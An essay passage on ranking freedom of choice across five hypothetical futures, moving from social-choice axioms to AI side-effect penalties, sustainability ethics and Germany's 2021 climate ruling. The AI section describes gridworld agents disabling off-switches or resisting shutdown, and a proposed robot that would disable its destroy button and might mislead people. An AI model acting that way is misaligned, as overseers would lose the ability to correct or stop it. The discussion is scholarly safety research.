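Economists call the collection of options open to a person or a society an opportunity set. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank such sets by the freedom they offer. They wanted a ranking that ignores how much anyone likes the options, because they thought the intrinsic value of freedom should not depend on that. Write A ≿ B for "A offers at least as much freedom as B", A ≻ B for "A offers more" and A ~ B for "A and B offer the same". Their three axioms are:

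- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** {x} ~ {y} for all x and y. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever the option is.
- **Strict monotonicity:** {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. Having two options gives more freedom than having one of them.
- **Independence:** if x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≿ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≿ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to two sets never changes their order.

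Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one reflexive and transitive ranking satisfies all three. Under this ranking, A ≿ B exactly when A has at least as many members as B. In their abstract, they call this the "naive principle" of counting the available options.

The five futures illustrate the proof. By the first axiom, {F4} ~ {F1}. Adding F5 to both sides gives {F4, F5} ~ {F1, F5}, by independence. The first axiom also gives {F5} ~ {F2}, and adding F1 to both sides gives {F1, F5} ~ {F1, F2}. By transitivity, {F4, F5} ~ {F1, F2}. Replacing one member at a time in this way turns any set into any other set of the same size, so sets of equal size always tie.

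Independence guarantees that adding the same further options to both sides of {x, y} ≻ {x} preserves the ranking, so a set with one extra member ranks above the set without it. A set of three therefore ranks above any two of its own members. Those two tie with every other pair, so the set of three ranks above every pair, and only the number of options can affect the ranking.

Anyone who accepts the axioms must therefore say that a choice between permanent authority and extinction offers as much freedom as a choice between expansion into space and a stable population on Earth. They must also say that it offers more freedom than F3 alone, although all three communities score F3 above both F4 and F5. Pattanaik and Xu were ranking only freedom, so someone could accept their ranking and still prefer F3 for other reasons. Dewey's suggestion rules that out, because it measures what humanity stands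 to lose only by the number of options.

Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, traced the result to the first axiom. If we give each option a positive weight and rank sets by their total weight, the ranking always satisfies monotonicity and independence, but the first axiom forces all the weights to be equal. She compares an option that guarantees good nutrition and basic liberties with one that means starvation and severe restrictions on liberty, and doubts that the two should count equally, even when each is the only option available. In our example, weights of 3 for F1 and F2 and 1 for F4 and F5 would put {F1, F2} ahead of {F4, F5} by 6 to 2, but choosing those weights requires judging the futures.

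Klemisch-Ahlert also showed that if nobody chooses any weights, two sets can be compared only when one contains the other, because only those comparisons hold under every assignment of positive weights. So {F1, F2, F3} ranks above {F1, F2}, but {F1, F2} and {F4, F5} can't be compared. This rule helps when an accident closes off F2 and opens nothing in its place, but not when a decision, such as the settlement treaty, improves the prospects of some futures at the expense of others. It also assumes that every added option has some positive value, which implies that a world gains freedom when extinction becomes an option.

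### How finely to describe a future

The number of open options depends on how finely people describe the futures, and the three axioms don't settle how finely to describe them. This is the problem of individuation. The list has five futures only because somebody divided them that way. If ten families might hold the permanent authority in F4, an analyst could list ten futures in place of one, and {F4, F5} would then have eleven members against two for {F1, F2}. B could reply by dividing F2 according to which festivals its descendants keep.

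One response is to count only differences that are large enough to matter. A traveller who can take a blue bus gains little from a red bus on the same route, and much more from a ferry to somewhere else. Pattanaik and Xu themselves named the neglect of similarity as the major failure of their independence axiom. Klemisch-Ahlert tried to repair it by placing options in a space with several dimensions, such as quantities of different goods. In her proposal, a new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the convex hull of the existing ones, the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes.

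If we place the futures on a line according to how far people have spread into space, with F2 at 0, F3 at 4 and F1 at 10, then F3 lies between the other two, and anyone who already has F1 and F2 gains no freedom from it. If the line instead measures how many ways of life exist side by side, F3 would probably lie beyond both F1 and F2 and add a good deal of freedom. Klemisch-Ahlert's method accounts for similarity, but someone still has to decide which similarities are relevant, and she acknowledges that some dimensions may matter more for freedom than others.

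We could try to avoid that decision by using the finest description physics allows, so that two futures count as different if a single grain of dust ends up in a different place. This is the collapse that the forum commenter predicted, and it leads to strange results. An Earth without people could still develop in an enormous number of ways, as mountains wear down and new species evolve, so F5 alone would add a vast number of futures to the total.

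A better defence of counting would be to count the choices people would still have within each future, rather than count each future as one option. People in F1, F2 and F3 would go on facing new choices for a long time, while F4 severely restricts human choice and F5 ends it. Counting this way seems to me the most sensible reading of Dewey's suggestion, and it ranks F4 and F5 below the others, as most readers would want. It does assume, however, that variety matters only when people can choose among its forms. Many would accept this value judgement, but C might object that some of the choices available in F1 are opportunities to cause suffering. We would also still need to decide what counts as one option, since a simple count could give a high score to someone who can choose among forty breakfast cereals but no political parties.

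### Freedom and the worth of the options

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to Pattanaik and Xu's result on more general grounds. In a reply published the same year, he found it odd to say that a person choosing among three options she regards as bad, awful and dismal is as free as one choosing among three she regards as good, excellent and superb. Sen thought we can't judge how much freedom people have without asking what they have reason to value.

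Klemisch-Ahlert reports that Sen distinguished freedom's instrumental role, as a means to getting good things, from its intrinsic importance, and held that it can have both. Because commodities and incomes are means, Sen proposed measuring a person's capabilities instead. These are the different combinations of things she is able to do and be, such as being well nourished and taking part in the life of the community. Some of these things are easy to quantify, but Klemisch-Ahlert cites the economist Wulf Gaertner's doubts about quantifying self-respect and happiness in one's job.

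The political philosopher Ian Carter has defended the opposing view, most fully in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argues that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning value that does not come from the value of the particular things one is free to do. Money is a rough comparison, since someone can reasonably want more of it even when she has enough for everything she currently wants to buy. Carter was arguing against the claim, associated with Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka, that only specific liberties matter and the overall amount of freedom does not. He thinks that if we build the worth of the options into the measure, we can no longer ask how much freedom people have separately from how good that freedom is for them.

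Carter is right that these are separate questions, and his argument gives people a reason to preserve options whose use they can't yet foresee. People make mistakes about what is valuable, and a future that looks useless today may turn out to be the one they need. But this reason only supports keeping more options. A community that can keep only two of three still needs some other basis for choosing which two. Carter also answers the individuation problem by measuring the extent of possible action in physical terms, using units of space and time of equal size. This is a principled way to compare the freedom of two prisoners when one has a larger cell. When the comparison is between whole futures, it favours F1, since expansion into space makes more room for action than anything on Earth could, and B would see no reason to accept that result as neutral.

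### Preferences people might come to have

The economist David Kreps found a way to value options that uses preferences without settling on a single preference. His paper *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979) concerns someone who must choose a set of options now and pick one member of it later. If a woman booking a restaurant for next week doesn't know whether she will want meat or fish, she has reason to prefer a restaurant that serves both, even though she will eat only one.

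Kreps assumed that a larger set is never worse than a smaller one it contains. He also assumed that if adding some options to a set brings no benefit, adding them to a larger set that contains it brings none either. He showed that a complete and transitive ranking of sets meets these two conditions exactly when somebody could have produced it with the formula

V(A) = Σₛ max u(x, s), taking the maximum over the options x in A.

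Here s is a preference the person might later have, and u(x, s) is the score of option x under that preference. For each possible preference, we find the highest score of any option in the set, then add up these scores. The scores already include any weights for more and less likely preferences.

We can apply this to the example by treating the outlooks of A, B and C as the three preferences people might later have.

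| Futures kept | Best for A | Best for B | Best for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 and F2 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 26 |
| F4 and F5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| F3 alone | 6 | 7 | 6 | 19 |
| F1, F2 and F3 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 26 |

The formula distinguishes keeping F1 and F2 from keeping F4 and F5, which counting could not do. Splitting F4 into ten versions no longer changes the total, because ten futures with the same scores have the same maximum as one. Listing A's outlook ten times would still distort the total, so the individuation problem now applies to preferences instead of futures. But F3 adds nothing once people have kept F1 and F2, although it is the only future that all three communities accept at a pass mark of 5.

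F3 drops out because Kreps was describing a single person who will learn what she wants and can then choose it. She has no use for a compromise if the menu already includes the best option for each preference she might have. Three communities that continue to disagree are in a different position because they will all get the same future. F1 would give them scores of 10, 2 and 3, and F2 would give them 2, 9 and 7, so neither future yields the formula's total of 26. The formula also adds scores across the three outlooks, which again raises the question of whether a 6 from A means the same as a 6 from C.

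The larger difficulty is deciding which preferences belong on the list. With all three outlooks included, adding F2 to F1 raises the total from 15 to 26, a gain of 11. If we leave out B, the gain is 4. If we also leave out C, the gain is zero, and we have no reason under the formula to protect F2.

We could make F3 valuable by adding a fourth preference, held by someone who scores each future by the lowest score any of the three communities gives it. She would give 2 to F1, 2 to F2 and 6 to F3, so keeping F3 would raise the total from 28 to 32. We could just as easily add a would-be ruler who scores F4 at 10 and everything else at 0. Then F4 would add 10 to any set that lacked it. We would need a moral reason to exclude him, because we can't call his preference unrealistic when Hopster counts historical precedent as support for a possibility and there have been many would-be rulers.

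Kreps's theorem cannot supply the list of preferences, and he never claimed that it would. In a lecture on freedom rankings, Ryan (2012) notes that Pattanaik and Xu's theorem produces a rule that anyone can apply, while Kreps's shows only that a ranking corresponds to some underlying structure of utilities. His theorem requires that someone has already ranked the sets, and several lists of preferences may fit the same ranking. People who use the formula to decide which futures to keep must instead begin with the list, so their values enter when they write it.

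### Options in small artificial worlds

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to stop AI systems from causing damage that nobody had told them to avoid. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward that its designers have defined. If the reward is only for carrying a box across a room, breaking a vase on the way doesn't reduce it, and the quickest route may go through the vase. Designers can't list everything a program should leave alone, so they looked for a general penalty on closing off possibilities. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post about work at DeepMind, expressed the hope that preserving a system's ability to pursue the right goal might be easier than teaching it that goal, and might lead to a "minimalistic form of value alignment".

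Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, began with the simplest version, which penalises a program for making its starting state unreachable. The trouble is that breaking one vase already incurs the full penalty, so a program that has broken one might as well break a hundred. They replaced this with a measure called relative reachability:

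d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

In this formula, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, and N is the number of possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the program could get from s to x. It is 1 if the program is already at x, falls as the path gets longer, and is 0 if there is no path. The formula gives the average loss of access across all states, and gains in access to one state never cancel losses elsewhere. The program receives its ordinary reward minus β times this penalty, where the designers choose β.

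Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in gridworlds, tiny simulated environments made of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, but a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Programs with the simple penalty pushed the box into the corner, while those with relative reachability took the longer route and achieved nearly the best possible score, averaged over 20 runs.

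In two other gridworlds, the program's behaviour depended on the baseline. In one, a hungry restaurant customer will eat a dish of sushi when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible loss, so the program takes the dish off the belt. In the other, the program earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt and break. Krakovna and colleagues tried using what would have happened if the program had never acted as the baseline. With the version of relative reachability that takes the length of journeys into account, the program rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. A third baseline, based on what would have happened if the program had skipped only its latest action, avoided both behaviours.

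Relative reachability penalizes the loss of an option even when another replaces it, unlike simple counting. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with "empowerment", an older measure of how much control an agent has over future states. If a program swaps the sushi on the belt for a vase, so that the vase is destroyed and the sushi survives, its empowerment may stay the same because it has lost one possibility and gained another. In our example, swapping F1 and F2 for F4 and F5 leaves the count at two, but relative reachability would give a penalty of 2/5 if each future is treated as either open or closed. It would give the same penalty for swapping F4 and F5 for F1 and F2. It protects whatever options are available under the baseline, which people who begin with bad options might reasonably not want.

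The choice of β also depends on values. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight settings in each environment and kept the one that performed best on a score that represented the designers' true preferences, which the program had no access to. This is a fair way to test whether a penalty can work, but nobody has such a score for the long-term future. They also proposed giving states different weights, as in Klemisch-Ahlert's weighted count, because "we often value the reachability of some states much more than others", and suggested learning those weights from human feedback.

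Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives a program a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for something it might have been asked to do. It then penalises actions that change how well the program could do those other things:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

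Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type i that the program could expect to collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The program's reward becomes R − λ × penalty/scale. R is the reward for its actual task, dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units, and λ controls how cautious the program is.

Turner and colleagues' method penalizes gains in a program's abilities as well as losses, because they wanted it to discourage both resisting correction and causing damage. A program that prevents its designers from switching it off is better able to do nearly everything, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

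Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds. The program had to avoid jamming a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, rescuing a vase only to return it to danger, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. Attainable utility preservation, using a model to look several steps ahead, achieved the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, measured against a baseline in which the program had never acted, failed the off-switch and vase tasks. Turner and colleagues attributed the difference to design choices that relative reachability could also adopt. Without the model, attainable utility preservation also failed the off-switch task.

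Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random. They used thirty by default, but five were enough. If five random goals can protect a crate and a person, perhaps nobody needs to know which goals matter. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others, since a jammed crate interferes with everything that involves moving it.

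That is evidence for preserving options without knowing their value, but it comes from worlds that their designers had already described in a helpful way. The random rewards were defined over states that recorded where the crate was and whether the person was unharmed. If the states had recorded only the program's own position, random goals would not have protected the person. Turner and colleagues expected that a small sample of goals somewhat related to the task would work better in environments the program can only partly observe. Designers must also choose a λ low enough for the program to act. In these experiments, the program never finished an episode by reaching its goal when λ was above 1.

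Later work keeps the idea but changes what designers have to supply. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues rewarded a program for remaining able to complete tasks it might receive later, and found that this too could give it an incentive to interfere with events around it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the auxiliary rewards with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That removes some guesswork about λ, but someone still has to say which outcomes are undesirable.

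### Measuring what people can achieve

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure the options of the machine. A robot might keep every room accessible to itself while locking people out. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should instead protect and increase the options of human beings. They measure a person's power in state s by

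W(s) = log₂ Σ_g V(s, g)^ζ

where g runs over the goals the person might have and V(s, g) is the probability that she would attain g if she pursued it. The estimate of V allows for her mistakes, her limited information and her expectations about other people. If she can choose among k goals and be certain of attaining whichever she picks, her power is log₂ k, so two goals give her one bit and four give her two.

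The exponent ζ expresses a preference for reliable options. With ζ = 2, someone choosing between two certain outcomes has one bit of power. For someone choosing between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes, the quantity inside the logarithm is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so she has zero bits. Extra options can also reduce power because people make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot deciding how many choices to offer would stop at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. Under Pattanaik and Xu's second axiom, by contrast, freedom grows with every option added.

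Heitzig and Potham tested their method in a gridworld with one robot and one person. The person wanted to reach a particular square but was behind a locked door she couldn't open. The robot did not know her goal and treated every open square as a place she might want to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that a program can help someone without guessing what she wants, at least when every candidate goal is a square on a small grid. Because the experiment included only one person, it did not test conflicts between people.

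If each of the five futures in our example is a separate goal, the formula runs into the familiar problem of valuing the choice between F1 and F2 the same as the choice between F4 and F5, at one bit each. Heitzig and Potham require the goals to cover every possible outcome, so we can't leave F4 and F5 off the list, but we could combine them into a single goal, "F4 or F5". Someone choosing between them would then have no power, while someone choosing between F1 and F2 would still have one bit. Combining F1 and F2 instead would reverse the result. Heitzig and Potham recognize that descriptions matter, and they advise against treating each final state as its own goal, partly because such a list would work badly when someone describes the world in more detail.

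Their full measure also includes power over time, which helps distinguish futures where people keep having choices from those where they don't. It adds up 2^(−ξW) across people, where W is each person's power, and a smaller sum is better. The parameter ξ sets how much priority the people with the least power receive. Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1 so that giving one person more power can never outweigh taking away another's last choice between two options.

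That protection is weaker than it sounds. Suppose three people have one bit each, which makes the sum 1.5. If one of them loses her last choice while the other two rise to three bits, the sum falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. A follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), gives the general condition. No gain to k other people who start with one bit each can make up for her loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting her last choice against gains to a billion others would require a ξ of about 30. By choosing ξ, the designer decides how many people's gains should outweigh one person's loss, which is an old question in ethics.

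In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham use a method similar to Pattanaik and Xu's. They state axioms and prove that most of their measure must therefore take a particular mathematical form. Under one axiom, neutrality, a person's power depends only on how attainable her possible goals are, not on which goals they are. This axiom plays much the same role as indifference between no-choice situations. Heitzig and Potham call the parameters that the axioms leave open "normative", and warn that a poor choice of goals, or of how finely to model the world, could produce "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets. They also expect their robot to behave in some ways that many people would object to. It would usually disable a button that allowed people to destroy it, because its destruction would permanently reduce people's power, and it might mislead people about one another if that helped them attain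 more goals.

Heitzig and Potham add that in very large settings their approach will face questions about population, including who counts as human. These questions are hard to postpone when considering the long-term future. Every person adds a positive term to the sum, and a smaller sum is better. So if the number of people can vary, the world with the fewest people scores best among worlds where everyone has the same power. F2 would rank above F1 for that reason alone, and A would call that a theory of value.

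## Leaving later generations free to choose

To measure freedom, somebody has to list the options, goals or preferences that count. Many writers on sustainability would rather not make that list for people who don't exist yet. They propose that people alive today pass on the means of living well and let later generations decide what living well means.

### Replacing what we use up

The economist Robert Solow gave this proposal its best-known form. In a 1992 lecture, *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, published by Resources, he argued that if "sustainability" is more than a slogan, it must mean preserving productive capacity for the indefinite future. We don't know what later people will want or what technology they will have, so we can hardly owe them particular goods. Zwarthoed's *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* quotes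 an earlier lecture in which Solow said that we owe them "a general capacity to create well-being". This capacity resembles John Rawls's primary goods, the all-purpose means that anyone has reason to want whatever their aims.

On Solow's view, the living may use up oil or ore if society replaces it with something else. In 1977 the economist John Hartwick derived a more precise rule. Under certain assumptions about technology, a society can run down a non-renewable resource and still keep its consumption constant, but it must invest all the rent from the resource (the revenue left after extraction costs) in machines, buildings and other capital that people can reproduce.

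Suppose a country has a forest worth 40 and factories worth 60. If it fells the forest and spends all 40 on new factories, its capital still totals 100 and its descendants have no complaint. If it spends 10 of the 40 on a festival, its capital falls to 90 and it has shortchanged them. But these totals depend on who priced the forest. A timber merchant might reach 40 by valuing the logs. Community B, which is attached to its valley, might say that only 80 in factories would make up for the loss, and some of its members might say that no amount would.

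Solow's rule relies on a judgement about value as well as technology. Engineers can tell us whether a filtration plant would clean the water as well as the forest did, but not whether clean water was all that mattered about the forest. Solow accepted that people may want to keep a few unique places, such as Yosemite, for their own sake, but he thought most natural resources matter for what they do, and that nobody could leave the world exactly as they found it.

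### Things without substitutes

Some economists replied that each generation must maintain its natural capital separately and may not make up for a lost forest with a factory. They call this strong sustainability and Solow's position weak sustainability. The environmental philosopher Alan Holland argued in the 1990s that the strong version protects much less than its supporters think. If they define natural capital by the services it provides to people, they have no reason to keep a forest once a machine provides the same services. Holland concluded that people who want to protect nature should aim to keep actual natural things in existence. The economist Herman Daly had set aside a demand of this kind as "absurdly strong sustainability", but Holland argued that it was not absurd.

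The philosopher Bryan Norton objected to Solow's way of measuring what we owe later people, which requires only that they be at least as well off as we are. By that measure, destroying a wild river doesn't wrong them if they end up richer. Norton thought it could wrong them even then, because some losses close off valuable possibilities that money does not bring back. He wanted communities to decide together which possibilities to keep open, and doubted that economists could work this out for them.

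Holland and Norton identify something that Solow's total leaves out, but they also need value judgements. There are far more natural things than anyone can protect, so Holland has to explain why a rare orchid deserves more effort than a particular gravel bank. Norton leaves that decision to the community, so its present members set the standard. Solow's rule also depends on a substantial claim about value, that well-being is what matters and one source of it can make up for another. Many of B's members would reject that claim, even though Solow seems to demand less agreement because he names no particular thing to keep.

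### Barry and the good life

The political philosopher Brian Barry looked for a position between these two. In his 1997 essay *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, he asks what each generation should sustain. He rejects the satisfaction of later people's preferences, because they might learn to enjoy artificial landscapes in which electronic birds sing above plastic trees. Barry thinks that "something horrible would have happened to human beings" who did not miss the real ones. He also rejects sustaining their chance to live a good life as we conceive it. We disagree about what a good life is, and even if we agreed, he thinks it would be presumptuous and unfair to choose for them. He concludes that later people should have the opportunity to live good lives by their own conception.

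We can't foresee those conceptions in detail, but we can know some of what they will require. A set of teaching notes on the essay, *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, lists adequate food, clean drinking water, clothing, housing, health care and education. Barry calls the interests behind such needs vital interests and holds that they have the same priority no matter when a person lives. He adds that later people must also be able to live in a world where nature is not wholly subordinate to consumer satisfaction.

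That addition is harder to justify from Barry's own starting point. People need food and schools under almost any conception of a good life, but they need unspoiled mountains only under some. Barry could reply that he asks only for the possibility, and that nobody would have to go hiking. But community A would still have to leave the mountain unmined, giving up ore it might use to fund hospitals, for the sake of a conception it doesn't share.

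Barry also has to decide how many later people the living must provide for. According to the notes, he thinks people can't be responsible for the physical conditions they inherit, but can be responsible for their own numbers. We must therefore leave enough for a population no larger than today's to live as well as we do, and if later people choose to increase their numbers, they must accept the consequences. He also saw no injustice among the living in limiting everyone to one child, according to the notes. This position keeps what we owe them manageable, but it disadvantages anyone whose idea of a good life centres on a large family, so Barry's proposal is less open to different ways of living than it first appears.

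### Preferences that earlier choices produce

Barry's plastic trees come from a 1973 article in *Science* by Martin Krieger. He suggested that there was very little wrong with them, because society shapes how people experience nature and could teach them to enjoy substitutes. If he was right, a generation could destroy the forests, raise its children to be happy without them, and point to their happiness as proof that it had done no harm.

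Of the five futures, B scores F2, a small stable population on Earth, at 9 and F1, expansion into space, at 2. Suppose A closes off F2 and B's grandchildren grow up on a space station. They might score F1 at 9 and F2 at 2. A's choice would be excellent by their scores, but it would also have produced those scores.

Keeping F2 open because we are unsure what later people will want doesn't solve this. As Zwarthoed points out, that argument assumes later preferences form independently of what we leave behind. If people adapt fully to what they inherit, a single option could satisfy them as well as a hundred. David Kreps's way of valuing flexibility has the same limitation because it starts from a fixed list of possible preferences.

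How far people adapt is partly an empirical question. According to the biophilia hypothesis, evolution has given humans an instinctive attraction to living things, so people raised without forests might miss them anyway. Zwarthoed reports that the evidence available to her better supported the opposite idea, biophobia, which holds that animals and plants tend to provoke fear. She also cites evidence that culture and education shape the wish for contact with nature.

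In *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, Westeren (2025) asks whether it matters that later people value their surroundings only because we forced them to get used to living there. He begins with some poplars near Oxford. When they were felled, the poet Gerard Manley Hopkins wrote, "After-comers cannot guess the beauty been." People have replanted the poplars twice since then, so walkers today can see that beauty for themselves, which nobody could do in the world Barry imagines.

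The difficulty also applies to people who preserve forests. Children who grow up among trees will probably learn to love them, and their parents will have caused that too. Every inheritance shapes the people who receive it, so anyone who objects to the plastic trees has to explain why one kind of influence is worse than another.

### The options that autonomy needs

Zwarthoed's explanation is that people should be able to form their preferences autonomously. To isolate the question, she imagines a world in which technology has taken over everything plants and animals do to keep people alive. People are materially as well off as the Western middle class today, and fully content. The sky, the seas and the rocks remain, but humans are the only living things. She asks whether the generations that created this world wronged the people in it.

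People who close an option for later generations may open others with the resources they save, so it isn't enough to say that they closed one. They might, for example, give up the golden-cheeked warbler and develop a vaccine against the common cold. Zwarthoed therefore looks for an account of which options people need, and finds one in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) by the philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz holds that an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life. She must have the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, adequate options to choose from, and freedom from coercion and manipulation.

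Raz explains adequacy with two imaginary people. A man trapped in a pit has enough food and water for life, but only trivial choices. A woman shares a small island with a dangerous animal that wants to eat her, so every choice she makes is about staying alive. Neither has adequate options, however many they have. Raz thinks options must also be varied enough to let people exercise all the capacities humans have an innate drive to use, and to leave any of them undeveloped if they prefer. These capacities include moving about, using the body and senses, engaging the imagination and affections, and occupying the mind.

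The world of plastic trees seems at first to offer adequate options, since people there could exercise in gyms, stimulate their senses with computer games and occupy their minds with mathematics. Zwarthoed therefore asks how far people must be able to develop their capacities. Raz wants everyone to be free to choose a life of self-realisation, in which a person develops her capacities to the full. Zwarthoed infers that adequate options must make full development possible. She still has to show that full development needs living things.

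Her evidence for this is suggestive, and she presents it cautiously. In one study, students proofread better after time in a nature reserve than after time in a city or relaxing indoors. But an artificial setting might have the same effect, and the benefit might depend on a liking for nature that later people would lack. She gives more weight to research on learning. Outdoors it is fairly clear what we can control, such as walking from one place to another, and what we can't, such as the weather. Someone looking for a job would find this much harder to tell. Psychologists have suggested that clear feedback of this kind builds confidence and a sense of competence. But all these studies compare people who have more or less contact with nature in a world that still contains it. For a world without nature, she relies on the idea that living things are complex and not designed by people, so without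 them people would meet complexity almost entirely in things other people had made.

This is a better answer than Barry's, because it explains why the inhabitants' contentment doesn't settle the matter. Its weak point is the move from adequate to full development. Community A could argue that life in low gravity would exercise the human body and imagination in ways nothing on Earth can, and that closing off F1 would therefore deprive later people of something autonomy requires. Zwarthoed accepts that her standard might demand too much of the living, and leaves it to a fuller theory of justice between generations to set the limit on what they owe.

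She does use the standard to settle some practical questions. Nobody has to preserve the AIDS virus or swarms of locusts. Leaving only pot plants would be too little, and so would storing seeds, because choosing to spend time among existing trees differs from choosing to plant a forest when you have never seen one. She considers it unreasonable to demand that each generation keep every past way of life available. B could not use her argument to secure its traditions, but might use it to secure the woods around the valley.

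Westeren defends a similar duty without trying to predict what later people will believe. He argues that future people's autonomy is valuable, that we can protect it today, and that we can understand what kinds of options it will require even if we can't foresee their conceptions of the good. Similarly, a teacher doesn't know whether a pupil will become a nun or an engineer, but she knows that the pupil will need to read and to have heard of more than one occupation. Westeren connects the duty to future people with trusteeship, in which one party looks after something on another's behalf.

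He wants climate policy to start from widely held beliefs about value, because policy is urgent and has to be justifiable to the people who bear its costs. On this approach, we protect later people's autonomy partly because people today believe in it. The living therefore set the standard, even though they are trying to leave as much as possible for later generations to decide.

### Is autonomy everyone's value?

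Many people would not put autonomy first. Some religious communities hope their children will accept the faith as given rather than as one option among several. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade, which protected the community's way of life and narrowed the children's options. Justice Douglas dissented in part because he thought the court should have asked the children what they wanted. Larmore has objected to basing liberal politics on autonomy because reasonable people disagree about it, as they do about other ideals of life.

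A defender can point out that autonomy leaves room for obedience, because someone with many options may still choose to enter a convent. But choosing a tradition from among several differs from growing up inside one, and some people value the latter more. Raz himself tied the value of autonomy partly to the kind of society people live in. He thought people can hardly prosper without autonomy in a society organised around personal choice, which leaves open whether we should pass on such a society.

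The duty also gives little guidance about extinction. F4, comfortable life under one permanent authority, fails Raz's test if people there can't choose free of coercion, but in F5 there is nobody to coerce. A catastrophe that killed the living would violate their autonomy. But if everyone decided to have no more children, a duty to leave later people adequate options would apply to no one. Community C could accept this, but A and B both score F5 at 0 and would need a separate reason to keep humanity going.

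### A constitutional right to freedom over time

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has tried to turn the idea into law. Its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* decided four complaints about the Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019. People usually call the case Neubauer, after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, one of the claimants. Eleven individuals from Germany and two environmental associations had filed one complaint in 2018, before the Act existed. Ten German minors filed another, and nine people living on German islands or near the coast, some of them also minors, filed a third. Fifteen people living in Bangladesh and Nepal filed the fourth.

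The Act required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, and set yearly limits for each sector of the economy until then. It left the government to set limits in 2025 for the years after 2030. The claimants thought the Act allowed Germany to emit far too much by 2030. Most of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so any limit on warming corresponds roughly to a fixed total of further emissions, known as a carbon budget.

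Two of the complaints put Germany's remaining budget at 3.465 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, based on its share of the world's population. The German Advisory Council on the Environment had calculated 6.7 gigatonnes, for a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C. The Act's yearly limits add up to about 7.4 gigatonnes from 2020 to 2030, assuming energy emissions fall steadily between the years for which it gives figures. That total includes methane and other gases that a carbon dioxide budget leaves out. Even so, Krämer-Hoppe (2021) notes in *The Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany* that the permitted emissions would nearly exhaust the country's remaining budget.

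The Federal Constitutional Court noted that nearly everything people do, including heating a home or wearing clothes, causes some emissions. Article 20a of the constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, partly out of responsibility for future generations. As the carbon budget runs out, that obligation will justify ever harsher restrictions on activities that cause emissions. Generous limits today therefore reduce what the claimants may lawfully do later. Because nobody can currently remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere on a large scale, the court required the legislature to justify this effect now, while it could still change course.

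The court then applied the principle of proportionality, under which the state may not restrict people's freedom more than its purpose warrants. One generation may not use up large parts of the budget while making only a small share of the cuts, if this would leave later generations with drastic cuts and serious losses of freedom. How much freedom they lose will depend partly on which alternatives exist by then. A ban on transport that emits carbon dioxide would restrict people's freedom far less if a clean transport system already existed, and building one takes time.

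This reasoning resembles Solow's, because it allows a new railway to make up for some of the lost permission to emit. But the court combined it with a physical limit that Germany can't meet by building more factories, which is closer to what his critics wanted.

The claimants won only on this point, and the court titled its press release *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful*. The court held the 2030 target and the yearly limits incompatible with fundamental rights insofar as the Act lacked adequate rules for setting targets from 2031. It left the target and limits in force and gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to supply these rules. It also required parliament to set the permitted amounts itself, not merely approve the government's figures. It did not find that the state had failed in its duty to protect the claimants' lives, health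 or property.

Within months, in the summer of 2021, Parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent, set a target of 88 per cent for 2040 with yearly targets in between, and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it made the Act more flexible by judging progress on total emissions over several years instead of on each sector's emissions every year.

### Which freedoms, and whose?

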